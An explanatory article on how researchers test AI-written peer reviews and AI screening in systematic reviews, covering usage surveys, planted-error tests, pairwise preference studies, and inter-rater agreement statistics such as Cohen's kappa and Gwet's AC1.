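# How experts and research communities check AI-assisted scientific review

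## What is AI-assisted scientific review, and why does it need checking?

In peer review, journals and conferences ask researchers to judge a colleague's work before publishing it. A journal editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who write reports on its errors, gaps and merits. The authors respond, usually by revising the manuscript, and the editor decides whether to publish it. In computer science, big conferences do most of what journals do in other fields, and they review thousands of papers at once. Their reviewers give each paper a numerical score as well as a written report, and the authors reply in a "rebuttal". An area chair (a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers) then leads the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection.

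A systematic review is a different task that covers a whole literature, such as every trial of a certain drug for a certain condition. The team sets a question and inclusion rules in advance, searches databases, and screens the titles and abstracts it finds, often thousands. It then reads the remaining papers in full, extracts their numbers and combines them. If the team wrongly excludes a relevant trial during screening, that trial's data will be missing from the combined result.

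### Where AI enters, and how much

In peer review, an AI reviewer is a language-model system that reads a manuscript and writes criticisms of it. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first credible AI reviews of full manuscripts to around 2023; earlier programs did smaller tasks, such as predicting from a paper's features whether a conference would accept it. By 2026, the AAAI conference had added one AI review, labelled as such, to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

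An AI system can also check a review that a person has written, pointing out vague or unsupported remarks that the reviewer can then choose to change. The ICLR conference tested this in 2025 in a randomized study of more than 20,000 reviews. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who did not know which version was which found them more informative.

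The third use is in systematic reviews, where the system sorts abstracts into relevant and irrelevant or extracts sample sizes and results from the papers that remain.

The most widely circulated figure for AI use in peer review comes from a survey of 1,645 researchers that the publisher Frontiers ran in May and June 2025. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (Frontiers, 2025) put the share of reviewers who use AI tools at 53%. However, Frontiers' companion article, *AI in peer review* (2025), describes the same 53% as reviewers who "have tried" AI, and the white paper behind both articles, *Unlocking AI's untapped potential* (2025), says that regular use remains limited. Most of the use is also shallow. According to *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), from NISO, a standards body for publishing and libraries, report writing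 was the most common task at 59%, followed by summarising (29%) and flagging misconduct (28%), while only around 19% of reviewers used AI to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument. NISO also reports that 24% had used AI for reviewing in 2024, which would mean that use doubled in a year. This looks like a misreading, because in the white paper 24% is the share of reviewers who had increased their use over the past year.

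A second publisher's survey, IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), found a lower figure, with 32% of respondents having used AI when reviewing. But only 348 of the 30,570 researchers invited replied, so the answers may mostly reflect who cared enough to reply.

The newest evidence suggests that some reviewers use language models in ways their conference forbids. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions, assigned each main-track reviewer to one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their own prose, but not to find the paper's weaknesses, suggest points to raise or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues then ran an anonymous survey, which drew 1,486 respondents. Of those under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of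 those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Only a minority of reviewers chose to respond, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that a review was written without AI just because the rules required it.

AI reviews need special checking because they can fail in ways that editors don't know from human reviews, though some failures are common to both. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) opens with a long list of complaints about human reviewers, including low agreement, missed major errors and bias towards certain authors. Its list for AI includes invented claims and sources, confidently stated errors, excessive leniency and openness to manipulation. An invented citation in fluent, specialist-sounding prose is hard to spot without looking it up, and a system that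 writes thousands of reviews can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

### The parts of a checking protocol

A human-in-the-loop protocol is a fixed procedure for having people check an AI system's output. To describe one fully, its designers have to settle five matters:

- what people check: a whole review, a single criticism, or a decision to keep or discard an abstract;
- who checks it, and how close their expertise is to the subject;
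- in what order, and above all whether the checkers form their own view before they see the system's;
- against what criteria;
- who decides when the person and the system disagree.

Real rules often leave some of these open. ICML's permissive policy holds reviewers responsible for the entire content of their reviews, whatever tools they used, and subjects them to discipline for hallucinated content. It also specifies which tasks they may hand over to AI. But it doesn't specify when to read an AI summary, so a reviewer may read it before the paper, after it, or in place of a careful reading of the hard parts, although the policy expects reviewers to read the whole main text. It also doesn't explain how to check a summary against the manuscript. A reviewer can therefore follow the policy and still pass on an AI's misreading of the paper.

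### Counting right and wrong answers

To measure how well a system does, someone has to decide which answers are right. This judgment is called the reference label, and it usually comes from an expert. For example, a system might screen 1,000 abstracts and an expert might independently label all of them.

| | Expert: relevant | Expert: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System keeps | 45 | 95 | 140 |
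| System discards | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the abstracts kept by the system that are relevant (45 of 140, or 32%). Recall is the share of the relevant abstracts that the system keeps (45 of 50, or 90%). Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and pair it with specificity, the share of irrelevant abstracts that the system discards (855 of 950, or 90%).

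The system and the expert agree on 900 of 1,000 abstracts. A program that discarded every abstract unread would agree with the expert on 950, but it would be useless because its recall would be zero. When one answer is much more common than the other, always giving the common answer produces high raw agreement.

When an AI reviewer criticizes a paper, precision is the share of its criticisms that are valid, and recall is the share of all possible valid criticisms that it makes. Specificity can't be measured, because nobody can count the invalid criticisms a reviewer didn't make. Recall is also hard to measure, because no complete list of a paper's flaws exists. Researchers commonly use the flaws that human reviewers found instead. If the AI reviewer finds a real error that all the human reviewers missed, its recall doesn't improve, and if the same list is used to judge validity, the finding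 counts as a false alarm.

### Why matching the human verdict is a weak test

The easiest reference label to obtain for a paper is a conference's existing decision on it. Most evaluations of AI reviewers have used some version of this, comparing the system's score or accept-or-reject recommendation with the human one. How informative a match is depends on how well human verdicts match each other, which organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have measured twice.

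In 2014 the two program chairs picked 170 of 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. They split the reviewers into two groups at random, split the area chairs by hand to keep expertise balanced, and allowed no contact between the two processes (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They duplicated a random 10% of submissions, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, divided those reviewers at random between the two copies, and did not tell the committees about the experiment (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

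| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not by much. If anything, the 2021 figure understates their disagreement, because the 580 papers that neither accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and each of these counts as an agreement. Excluding them raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%.

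An AI reviewer could take the place of the second committee in this comparison. In 2021, the two committees reached the same outcome on 77% of the papers. A program that rejected every paper would also have matched either committee on about 77%, because each committee rejected roughly that share. In 2014, both figures were about 74%. An AI reviewer that agrees with human verdicts three times in four may therefore be as good as a second panel of experts, or it may only have learned to reject most papers.

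The two NeurIPS 2021 committees disagreed more about the papers they rated most highly. They picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks, and only 3 papers were picked by both. Some of the disagreement is milder than it looks, because many papers are borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements over papers that an area chair had marked as able to go either way, the overall disagreement rate fell to 16.0%.

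Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. They modelled each score as a sum of three parts,

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $f_i$ is the quality of paper $i$ as all its reviewers see it, $b_j$ is the general harshness or generosity of reviewer $j$, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's private opinion of that paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, the model gave variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for private opinion. Once harshness is out of the way, then, half of the variation in scores comes from views that the other reviewers do not hold.

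Evidence from elsewhere agrees, though it is less direct. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a related model to nine years of public ICLR scores and simulated pairs of committees. The estimated rate of conflict was 20–25%, with no robust trend over the years. The main version of the model overestimated consistency when compared with the real NeurIPS experiment of 2021, so the ICLR figure may be low. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer put them in the same order 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The papers being compared had different reviewers, which lowers the figure.

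Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as Cortes and Lawrence illustrate with two committees that both accept papers by their number of references. They had no independent record of which papers deserved acceptance, so they compared reviewers' scores with citation impact seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation (0.051, with a standard error of 0.049). Among rejected papers there was a correlation, and they concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Human verdicts therefore still have some value for testing AI reviewers. In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, so an AI reviewer that keeps praising papers humans reject gives grounds for suspicion.

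Many AI reviewers criticize a paper without recommending whether to accept or reject it. This was true of most of the systems tested in *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026), so the researchers had to infer a recommendation from the tone of the text, and their results about recommendations changed depending on how they inferred them.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue that two reviews can reach the same recommendation while naming entirely different problems, and that the recommendation doesn't show whether any of those problems is real. Experts need to check the criticisms themselves, because authors revise in response to them and editors weigh them. The natural unit to check is the review item, a single criticism of one aspect of a paper, which a specialist can check against the manuscript and judge right or wrong. Kim, Yoon and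 colleagues had 45 scientists do this for 2,960 items. This kind of work is literally meta-review, because it judges the review rather than the paper, though conferences also use the word for the area chair's summary.

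## Do other ways of testing AI reviews give the same answer?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues had scientists judge whether each criticism in the human and AI reviews of 82 papers was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The best of the three, GPT-5.2, had on average a larger share of criticisms that met all three criteria than each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Such an audit takes hundreds of hours of specialists' time, and other researchers have used quicker tests. Some plant errors in a paper and count how many a reviewer finds. Others show judges a human review and an AI review of the same paper and ask which is better, or have people compare the output of several AI systems. AI reviewers do well in most of these tests too, but the tests measure different things, and a system that does best in one can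 do badly in another.

### Planting errors in papers

In a planted-error test, researchers rewrite parts of a paper to add specific faults, then give it to the reviewer. Because they know which faults they added, they can measure recall for those faults without a complete list of everything wrong with the paper.

In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers assessed reports of clinical trials, without knowing that researchers had planted methodological errors in the three reports used, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments. In October 2026, Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his colleagues posted a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, for which they gave the same reports to 15 language models. According to the Polish news site Interia, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted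 errors, while the human reviewers had found 27%. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half. None of the models had been trained specifically to assess medical papers.

The models might have seen the old papers during training, so Rust's group repeated the test on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access and couldn't compare the altered text with the original. Detection still reached 99%, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

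The comparison with people is much weaker. The 2008 study didn't ask its reviewers to list every error. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the comparison was somewhat unfair because a language model keeps searching for errors. A human reviewer who finds that the randomization is broken has grounds to reject the paper and may well stop there. If the paper contains ten planted errors, this reviewer scores 10%, even though the editor has enough information to decide. Rust's group acknowledges this problem. The models can also draw on current guidelines for clinical trials, some of which researchers had not widely adopted in 2008. A fair comparison would need present-day reviewers who are told to report every error they can find. Both objections make the human figure of 27% look too low, but neither gives reason to doubt the models' 96%.

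A reviewer that complained about everything would score well on a test that only counts the errors found, so false alarms matter as much. When Rust's group ran the models on unaltered papers, they reported faults in 14–29% of cases. Interia doesn't specify whether a "case" is a whole paper or a single possible fault, but if it is a single possible fault, we can do a rough calculation. Suppose a model checks for 1,000 possible faults, of which 100 are really there. At 96% recall it flags 96 of those 100, along with 126 to 261 of the 900 that aren't there, so only 27–43% of its flags are correct. That share would be lower for papers with fewer real faults, and most submissions presumably have fewer than a paper that someone has deliberately damaged.

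However, some of the flags on unaltered papers may be correct. The models' most common complaint about articles from leading medical journals was that the conclusions went further than the results, which is a real weakness in many published papers. Papers in other fields contain errors too. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a Stanford-led study, probably *To Err Is Human* by Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in which an AI tool found an average of 5.9 objective errors per NeurIPS paper in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Since that tool can also raise false alarms, its count can't be used to determine how many of another model's flags are valid. Somebody who knows the field has to read each flagged passage, and planted errors were supposed to avoid that laborious work.

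Other tests of error detection have produced far lower figures than 96%. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested 12 AI systems using 15 papers with planted errors. A panel of language models judged whether each review had found each error, and one of the researchers checked the panel's work on an astrophysics paper without seeing its verdicts. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested their own AI reviewer on planted logical errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced a test based on 91 real errors from 83 published papers, each error serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction.

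| Test | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's group, 2008 papers | Planted in reports of clinical trials | 96% (best model) |
| Rust's group, 2026 papers | Planted in reports of clinical trials | 99% (best model) |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Planted in one astrophysics paper | 31% (12 systems combined, human count) |
| Fang and colleagues | Planted logical errors | 27% (best system) |
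| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | Real errors | About 21% (best model) |

These tests differ in field, kind of error and model, so the table can't show which difference matters most. The models' age surely accounts for some of the gap, since those tested on real errors were from 2025. Fang and colleagues' system is also small, with 8 billion parameters. But clinical trials are probably unusually easy to check, because they follow strict methodological rules and a reviewer can look for departures from them. Astrophysics papers have no comparable checklist. The 96% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of errors that an AI reviewer finds in papers generally.

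In the human check in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, only the panel credited a system with finding an error, so the panel's detection rate for this paper was 34.8%, compared with the researcher's 31.1%. This is reassuring about the detection counts, at least for one paper and one annotator. A different, less reliable panel judged false alarms, and nobody compared its verdicts with a person's.

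### Choosing between two whole reviews

Planted errors can't test whether a reviewer recognises an original idea or gives the authors useful advice, but judges can consider both when they compare whole reviews.

King and Worthington compared AI and human reviews using material from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays researchers to review colleagues' drafts before they go to a journal. According to Times Higher Education, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers submitted between 2019 and 2026 and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. Another company's model, GPT-5.5, then judged the pairs by rapidPeer's criteria. Three former editors of leading journals used the same criteria to judge 10 pairs that King and Worthington picked at random. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair, and the editors chose it 87% of the time. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all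 seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and use of sources.

The human reviews set a high standard, since rapidPeer pays its reviewers well and journal editors have reportedly described their work as among the best they see. King said he had expected the study to justify human reviewing.

Still, ten pairs leave a lot of uncertainty. The 87% figure matches 26 of 30 judgments but no whole number of pairs out of ten, so each of the three editors presumably judged all ten pairs. If the 30 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true preference rates reasonably compatible with the data) would run from 69% to 96%. They aren't independent, because editors who judge the same pair read the same two reviews, so one particularly weak human review could produce three votes for AI.

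Counting pairs is safer. If there were no ties, the human reviews received four votes in total. A review needs two of the three votes to win its pair, so the human reviews won at most two pairs and the AI reviews won at least eight of the ten.

| Pairs won by AI reviews | 95% confidence interval for the true win rate | Chance of so one-sided a result if editors had no preference |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44–97% | 11% |
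| 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% | 2% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% | 0.2% |

In the first case, the result would be compatible with no preference. In the other two, the editors probably did prefer the AI reviews, but the true rate could be anywhere from a little over half to nearly all. These intervals also don't account for the choice of editors. Another three might have different tastes, and we can't calculate how different from these votes.

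The main criticism of the experiment is that the judges didn't see the papers. More pairs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't fix this. The political scientist Musgrave raised the problem in a newsletter, drawing partly on a critical review of King and Worthington's paper that Musgrave had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write. Without the paper, a judge can tell whether a criticism is clear, specific and relevant to the criteria, but often can't tell whether it is true. A review that confidently reports a missing control group would look excellent even if the paper described one. The experiment could therefore have measured how well the reviews were written more than how well the reviewers understood the papers.

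Musgrave also objects that King and Worthington ran no placebo test, though they acknowledge that language models tend to favour text written by language models. Using GPT-5.5 to judge Claude's reviews prevents a model from favouring its own writing, but it doesn't remove a general bias towards machine-written text. One suitable test would be to have a model rewrite each human review without changing its points. If the rewritten reviews started to win, the judges' preference would be mostly about how the reviews are written. Another would be to insert false criticisms into some AI reviews and see whether their ratings fell.

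Length may also have played a part. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) measured what share of the concerns raised by a paper's human reviewers also appeared in an AI review. On ICLR papers, reviews by a GPT model covered 52% of them, while one human review covered 27% of the concerns raised by the others. But the median GPT review contained 36 concerns and the median human review 11. Once the researchers controlled for length, GPT was about level with the human baseline. Every concern in the GPT reviews also came with a proposed action, compared with 69% of those in human reviews. A judge who scores a review against a list of desirable features will tend to reward both the greater number of concerns and the proposed actions.

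This matters because a long list isn't necessarily what an editor needs. Musgrave thinks human reviewing at its best picks out the most important issues and works through them, rather than recording every small defect. Musgrave also accepts that language models have real advantages, including broad knowledge and the ability to read the last page as attentively as the first. The results on planted errors support the claim about attentive reading. So some of the editors' preference may well reflect better reading, but the experiment can't show how much.

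### Ranking several AI systems by human preference

Fang and colleagues compared AI reviewers with each other. Their system, ProReviewer, reads a manuscript one part at a time and keeps a log of the paper's claims, its own open questions and what it has found. In their example, a paper's introduction claims that a method is robust across domains. ProReviewer records the claim, finds that the experiments cover only one domain, and marks the claim accordingly. Each strength or weakness in the final review has to cite entries in the log, so a reader can see what a criticism is based on.

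Human evaluators then judged the systems' reviews on four qualities: whether authors could act on the review, whether it pointed to specific parts of the paper, how technically deep it was, and whether it justified its criticisms. Fang and colleagues report that the evaluators preferred ProReviewer to every rival on three of the four. Hiding the systems' names in such comparisons can keep evaluators from favouring the researchers' own system, though they may still favour a certain style.

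A set of choices between pairs doesn't directly give a ranking, especially if some systems have never met. The Bradley–Terry model solves this by giving each system $i$ a positive number $s_i$, its strength, and assuming that the probability of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

For example, suppose reviews from system A win 30 of 40 comparisons with system B, and B wins 24 of 36 comparisons with system C. A wins three times for every loss to B, so its strength is three times B's. By the same reasoning, B's strength is twice C's. If C's strength is 1, B's is 2 and A's is 6. The model then predicts that A would beat C with probability 6/(6 + 1), or about 86%, even though no judge has compared the two. When judges have compared every pair, the results are rarely this consistent, and a computer program finds the strengths that make the observed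 choices most probable.

If the editors' votes in King and Worthington's experiment split 26 to 4, the AI reviews had 6.5 times the strength of the human ones on the same scale.

The model's predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths, so a system can top the ranking because its reviews are excellent or because the others are very poor. The model also assumes that reviews differ along a single scale from worse to better. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 60 of 100, and C beats A in 60 of 100. This could easily happen if one system were more thorough, another clearer and the third more accurate. Each has won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the model gives them equal strength, and the scores don't show that each system tends to beat one rival and lose to the other. This is a good reason to ask about separate qualities, as Fang and colleagues did, and to publish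 the pairwise results along with the scores.

A small panel's ranking has the same weakness as the votes of three editors. An evaluator who likes detailed reviews will favor them in every comparison, so hundreds of choices may still reflect only a few people's tastes. A confidence interval that treats each choice as independent will therefore be too narrow.

Fang and colleagues also tested the systems on planted logical errors, and ProReviewer, the evaluators' favourite, again did best. But it found only 27% of the errors, against 21% for its strongest rival. People also checked the log against the manuscripts. The log entries supported 98.3% of the review points that cited them, but only 87.2% of the cited entries were faithful to the paper, so a criticism can match the log and still be wrong.

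### Which findings depend on the test

AI reviews did better than human ones in Rust's test, in King and Worthington's pairs and in the audit by Kim, Yoon and colleagues. These results have different weaknesses, so the AI reviewers' lead is unlikely to come entirely from one flawed method. Much of the gap in Rust's test may exist because reviewers stopped at the first fatal flaw, but that can't explain why former editors preferred AI reviews. The editors may have been swayed by polished writing, which doesn't help a model find a broken randomization procedure. In the audit, scientists had to decide whether each criticism was correct, so good prose alone shouldn't have been enough for the AI reviews to do better. ProReviewer's human evaluation isn't relevant here because it compared AI systems only with each other.

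The size of the lead is hard to compare across tests. A ratio of 96 to 27 and a preference of 87% measure different things, and neither gives the share of criticisms that are valid. Absolute performance varies even more. An editor of clinical trials has good reason to run a current model over a manuscript's methods, while an editor in astrophysics should expect it to miss a lot.

Researchers have found false criticisms wherever they looked for them, but how often they occur is the least certain number in these studies. A panel that reads only the reviews can't count them. A planted-error test shows how many flags a reviewer raises on unaltered papers, but an expert still has to decide which of those flags are wrong.

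The tests also rest on different ideas of what a good review is. Rust's test gives a very low score to the 2008 reviewer who found the broken randomization, recommended rejection and stopped, and a judge rating seven areas probably would too. But that review may have been the most useful of all to the editor who had to decide on the paper.

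## How far do experts agree with one another?

In the audit by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, a single scientist judged the criticisms of most papers. For 27 of the 82 papers, a second scientist independently judged every criticism, so 908 review items have two expert verdicts each. If two experts often disagree about the same criticism, a reviewer's score depends partly on who judged it.

Fewer items have two verdicts on significance or on evidence, because the scientists didn't rate every item on these. They rated significance, on three levels, only for items they had called correct, and evidence only for those they had also found at least marginally significant.

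| Judgment | Items written by | Items | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Humans | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| | AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| | All | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | Humans | 470 | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| | AI | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| | All | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Evidence | Humans | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
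| | AI | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| | All | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two scientists gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 are both meant to correct it for chance agreement. For the same verdicts on correctness, kappa is 0.28 and AC1 is 0.82.

### How one set of verdicts gives 0.28 and 0.82

Both coefficients have the form

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

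where $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0. The coefficients differ only in $p_e$. For two judges and $q$ possible answers,

$$p_e^{(\kappa)} = \sum_{k} p_{1k}\,p_{2k}, \qquad p_e^{(\mathrm{AC1})} = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k} \pi_k(1-\pi_k).$$

Here $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items to which the first and second judges give answer $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the average of these two shares.

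In the audit, both scientists called 743 items correct, both called 36 incorrect, and they split on 129. That makes 1,615 "correct" verdicts out of 1,816, or 88.9%. If both scientists used the word at that rate, kappa's chance agreement is 0.889² + 0.111² = 0.803, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.858 - 0.803}{1 - 0.803} \approx 0.28.$$

AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 0.197, and

$$\mathrm{AC1} = \frac{0.858 - 0.197}{1 - 0.197} \approx 0.82.$$

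(Strictly, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, Cohen's kappa keeps the two judges' shares separate. Pooling them gives a close relative called Scott's pi, which comes out the same here to two decimals.)

When there are two possible answers, kappa's figure for chance agreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random match, and AC1's is the probability that they differ, so the two figures add up to one.

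Kappa's formula compares the scientists with two people who ignore the items but say "correct" as often as the scientists do. Since both say it 89% of the time, they agree on 80% of items by chance. Gwet's formula can be read as describing judges who mostly know the answer and toss a fair coin on the hard items. It estimates the amount of guessing from how mixed the verdicts are. An even split between "correct" and "incorrect" implies that everyone is guessing, so chance agreement reaches its maximum of 0.5. Chance agreement falls towards zero as the verdicts become more uniform, because this implies less guessing.

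Each baseline follows from a model of how people would label items, so neither figure measures how much guessing went on. *Multi-Label Agreement* points out that the word "chance" can hide this.

### Why statisticians dispute the choice

Critics of kappa point to cases where raters agree almost completely but kappa is zero. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 cases for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and kappa was reported as 0.00 for both. (When raters agree on every case and use only one label, kappa is zero divided by zero, so it is undefined.) *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts Gwet's objection that kappa's baseline treats every rating as if it had been assigned at random. It also gives the reply of Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very hard to reach, on any measure,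 when the things being rated are nearly all alike. For example, if 98 of 100 criticisms are correct, two judges have only two chances to show that they can recognise an incorrect one.

AC1 can also mislead, because it can be high when raters agree only by chance. The two people who ignore the items and say "correct" 89% of the time have an expected raw agreement of 80.3%. Their kappa is correctly zero, but their AC1 is (0.803 − 0.197)/(1 − 0.197), or 0.75. The scientists' 0.82 is only slightly higher, which makes it much less impressive.

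In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) use a real example to recommend AC1, but their own counts support the case for kappa. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues consider kappa's value a distortion. However, one evaluator never chose "community", another chose it 4 times and the third 6 times. Given the 84% agreement, this means that nine trials were labeled "community" by at least one evaluator, only one of those by two evaluators, and none by all three. Anyone looking for the community-randomized trials would have had good reason to distrust these labels.

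Simulations haven't settled the matter either. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and found kappa a poor estimator of agreement and AC1 a good one. But its benchmark was Holley and Guilford's G, which for two answers is raw agreement on a different scale ($2p_o - 1$), so any coefficient close to raw agreement was bound to do well. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites other simulations, by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did, which is an advantage in small studies. It also cites Vach and Gerke, who object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated instead of improving the estimate of the original one. This seems right, and the choice between the two depends on whether the user cares about verdicts in general or about the rare ones.

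"Incorrect" verdicts are rare, but they matter most for checking AI reviews because they identify false criticisms. When one scientist in the audit called an item incorrect, the other agreed 36% of the time. That is more than the 11% expected by chance, but a single "incorrect" verdict is still weak evidence. When one scientist called an item correct, the other agreed 92% of the time. Kappa is low because the scientists often disagreed about which items were incorrect, and AC1 is high because "correct" verdicts are so common.

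The scientists agreed more about which AI-written criticisms were incorrect than about which human-written ones were. Kappa reflects this difference (0.47 for AI, 0.12 for human), but raw agreement and AC1 are almost the same for both groups. At least one scientist called 98 human-written items incorrect, but both did for only 11. For AI-written items, the figures are 67 and 25. The share of "incorrect" verdicts is similar in the two groups (10% and 14%), so skewed labels can't explain most of the gap in kappa. Agreement may be higher for AI criticisms because AI reviewers had to state a main point and quote supporting passages, which makes misreadings easier to catch. The counts are small and come from only 27 papers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

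Kim, Yoon and colleagues report AC1 alongside kappa and raw agreement, which is good practice. But they call their AC1 of 0.82 "almost perfect", a label that Landis and Koch devised for kappa. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1 at all. A reader given only the AC1 would think that the scientists almost always recognised the same errors. Kappa alone would not show that they gave the same verdict on six items in seven. Publishing the three counts (743, 129 and 36) avoids both problems and lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

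### Why experts disagree, and what can be done

Nobody has sorted the 129 disagreements about correctness by cause, but the scientists' comments on individual items show several causes, which need different remedies.

Some disagreements are probably mistakes. An AI reviewer complained that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, and a scientist replied that lines 489–496 describe the correction. Someone who skimmed those lines could easily have marked the complaint correct. Practice items with known answers can catch such mistakes before rating starts, but Kim, Yoon and colleagues held no training or calibration session. The raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* first scored a calibration sample of 20 models. Their largest disagreements were at the boundary between two adjacent levels, and they resolved these by discussion before scoring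 the rest. The agreement figures come from the calibration sample, so they don't show how much the discussion helped.

Vague criteria cause disagreement even among careful judges. Scientists in the audit had to mark an item incorrect if any aspect of its main point was wrong or unclear, so one answer had to cover both truth and clarity. On one item, a scientist commented, "I wouldn't say it is correct or incorrect." In another case, a reviewer criticized how a paper on a blazar (a galaxy whose jet points towards Earth) calculated the jet's power. One scientist rejected the criticism because the paper had used a different formula from the one the reviewer described. The other gave credit for the broader concern about applying a low-frequency relation to a high-frequency measurement. The two scientists might have agreed on both the literal claim and the underlying concern if they had been asked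 about each separately.

In *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether better instructions help people agree. Two PhD students with reviewing experience sorted passages from reviews of language-technology papers by type of "lazy thinking", such as dismissing a result as unsurprising without giving a reason. The students first used a conference's existing guidelines, then versions with added categories and fuller descriptions, and finally received worked examples as well. A new group of PhD students later repeated all three rounds.

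| Instructions | Passages | Kappa, first pair | Kappa, new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing guidelines | 50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Fuller guidelines | The same 50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Fuller guidelines and worked examples | 50 new ones | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Agreement rose so little with the fuller wording that the change could be luck, and the first pair had already seen the passages once. It rose more with the worked examples, but the passages were also new and may have been easier. Both groups labelled the same passages, so easier passages could explain the improvement in both. Still, the new group improved by a similar amount without having helped write the guidelines, so better instructions probably do help, although a lot of disagreement remained.

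Agreement also depends on the question. People can agree that something is wrong with a criticism but disagree about what to call it. When three annotators only had to decide whether a passage was a candidate for lazy thinking, kappa was 0.82.

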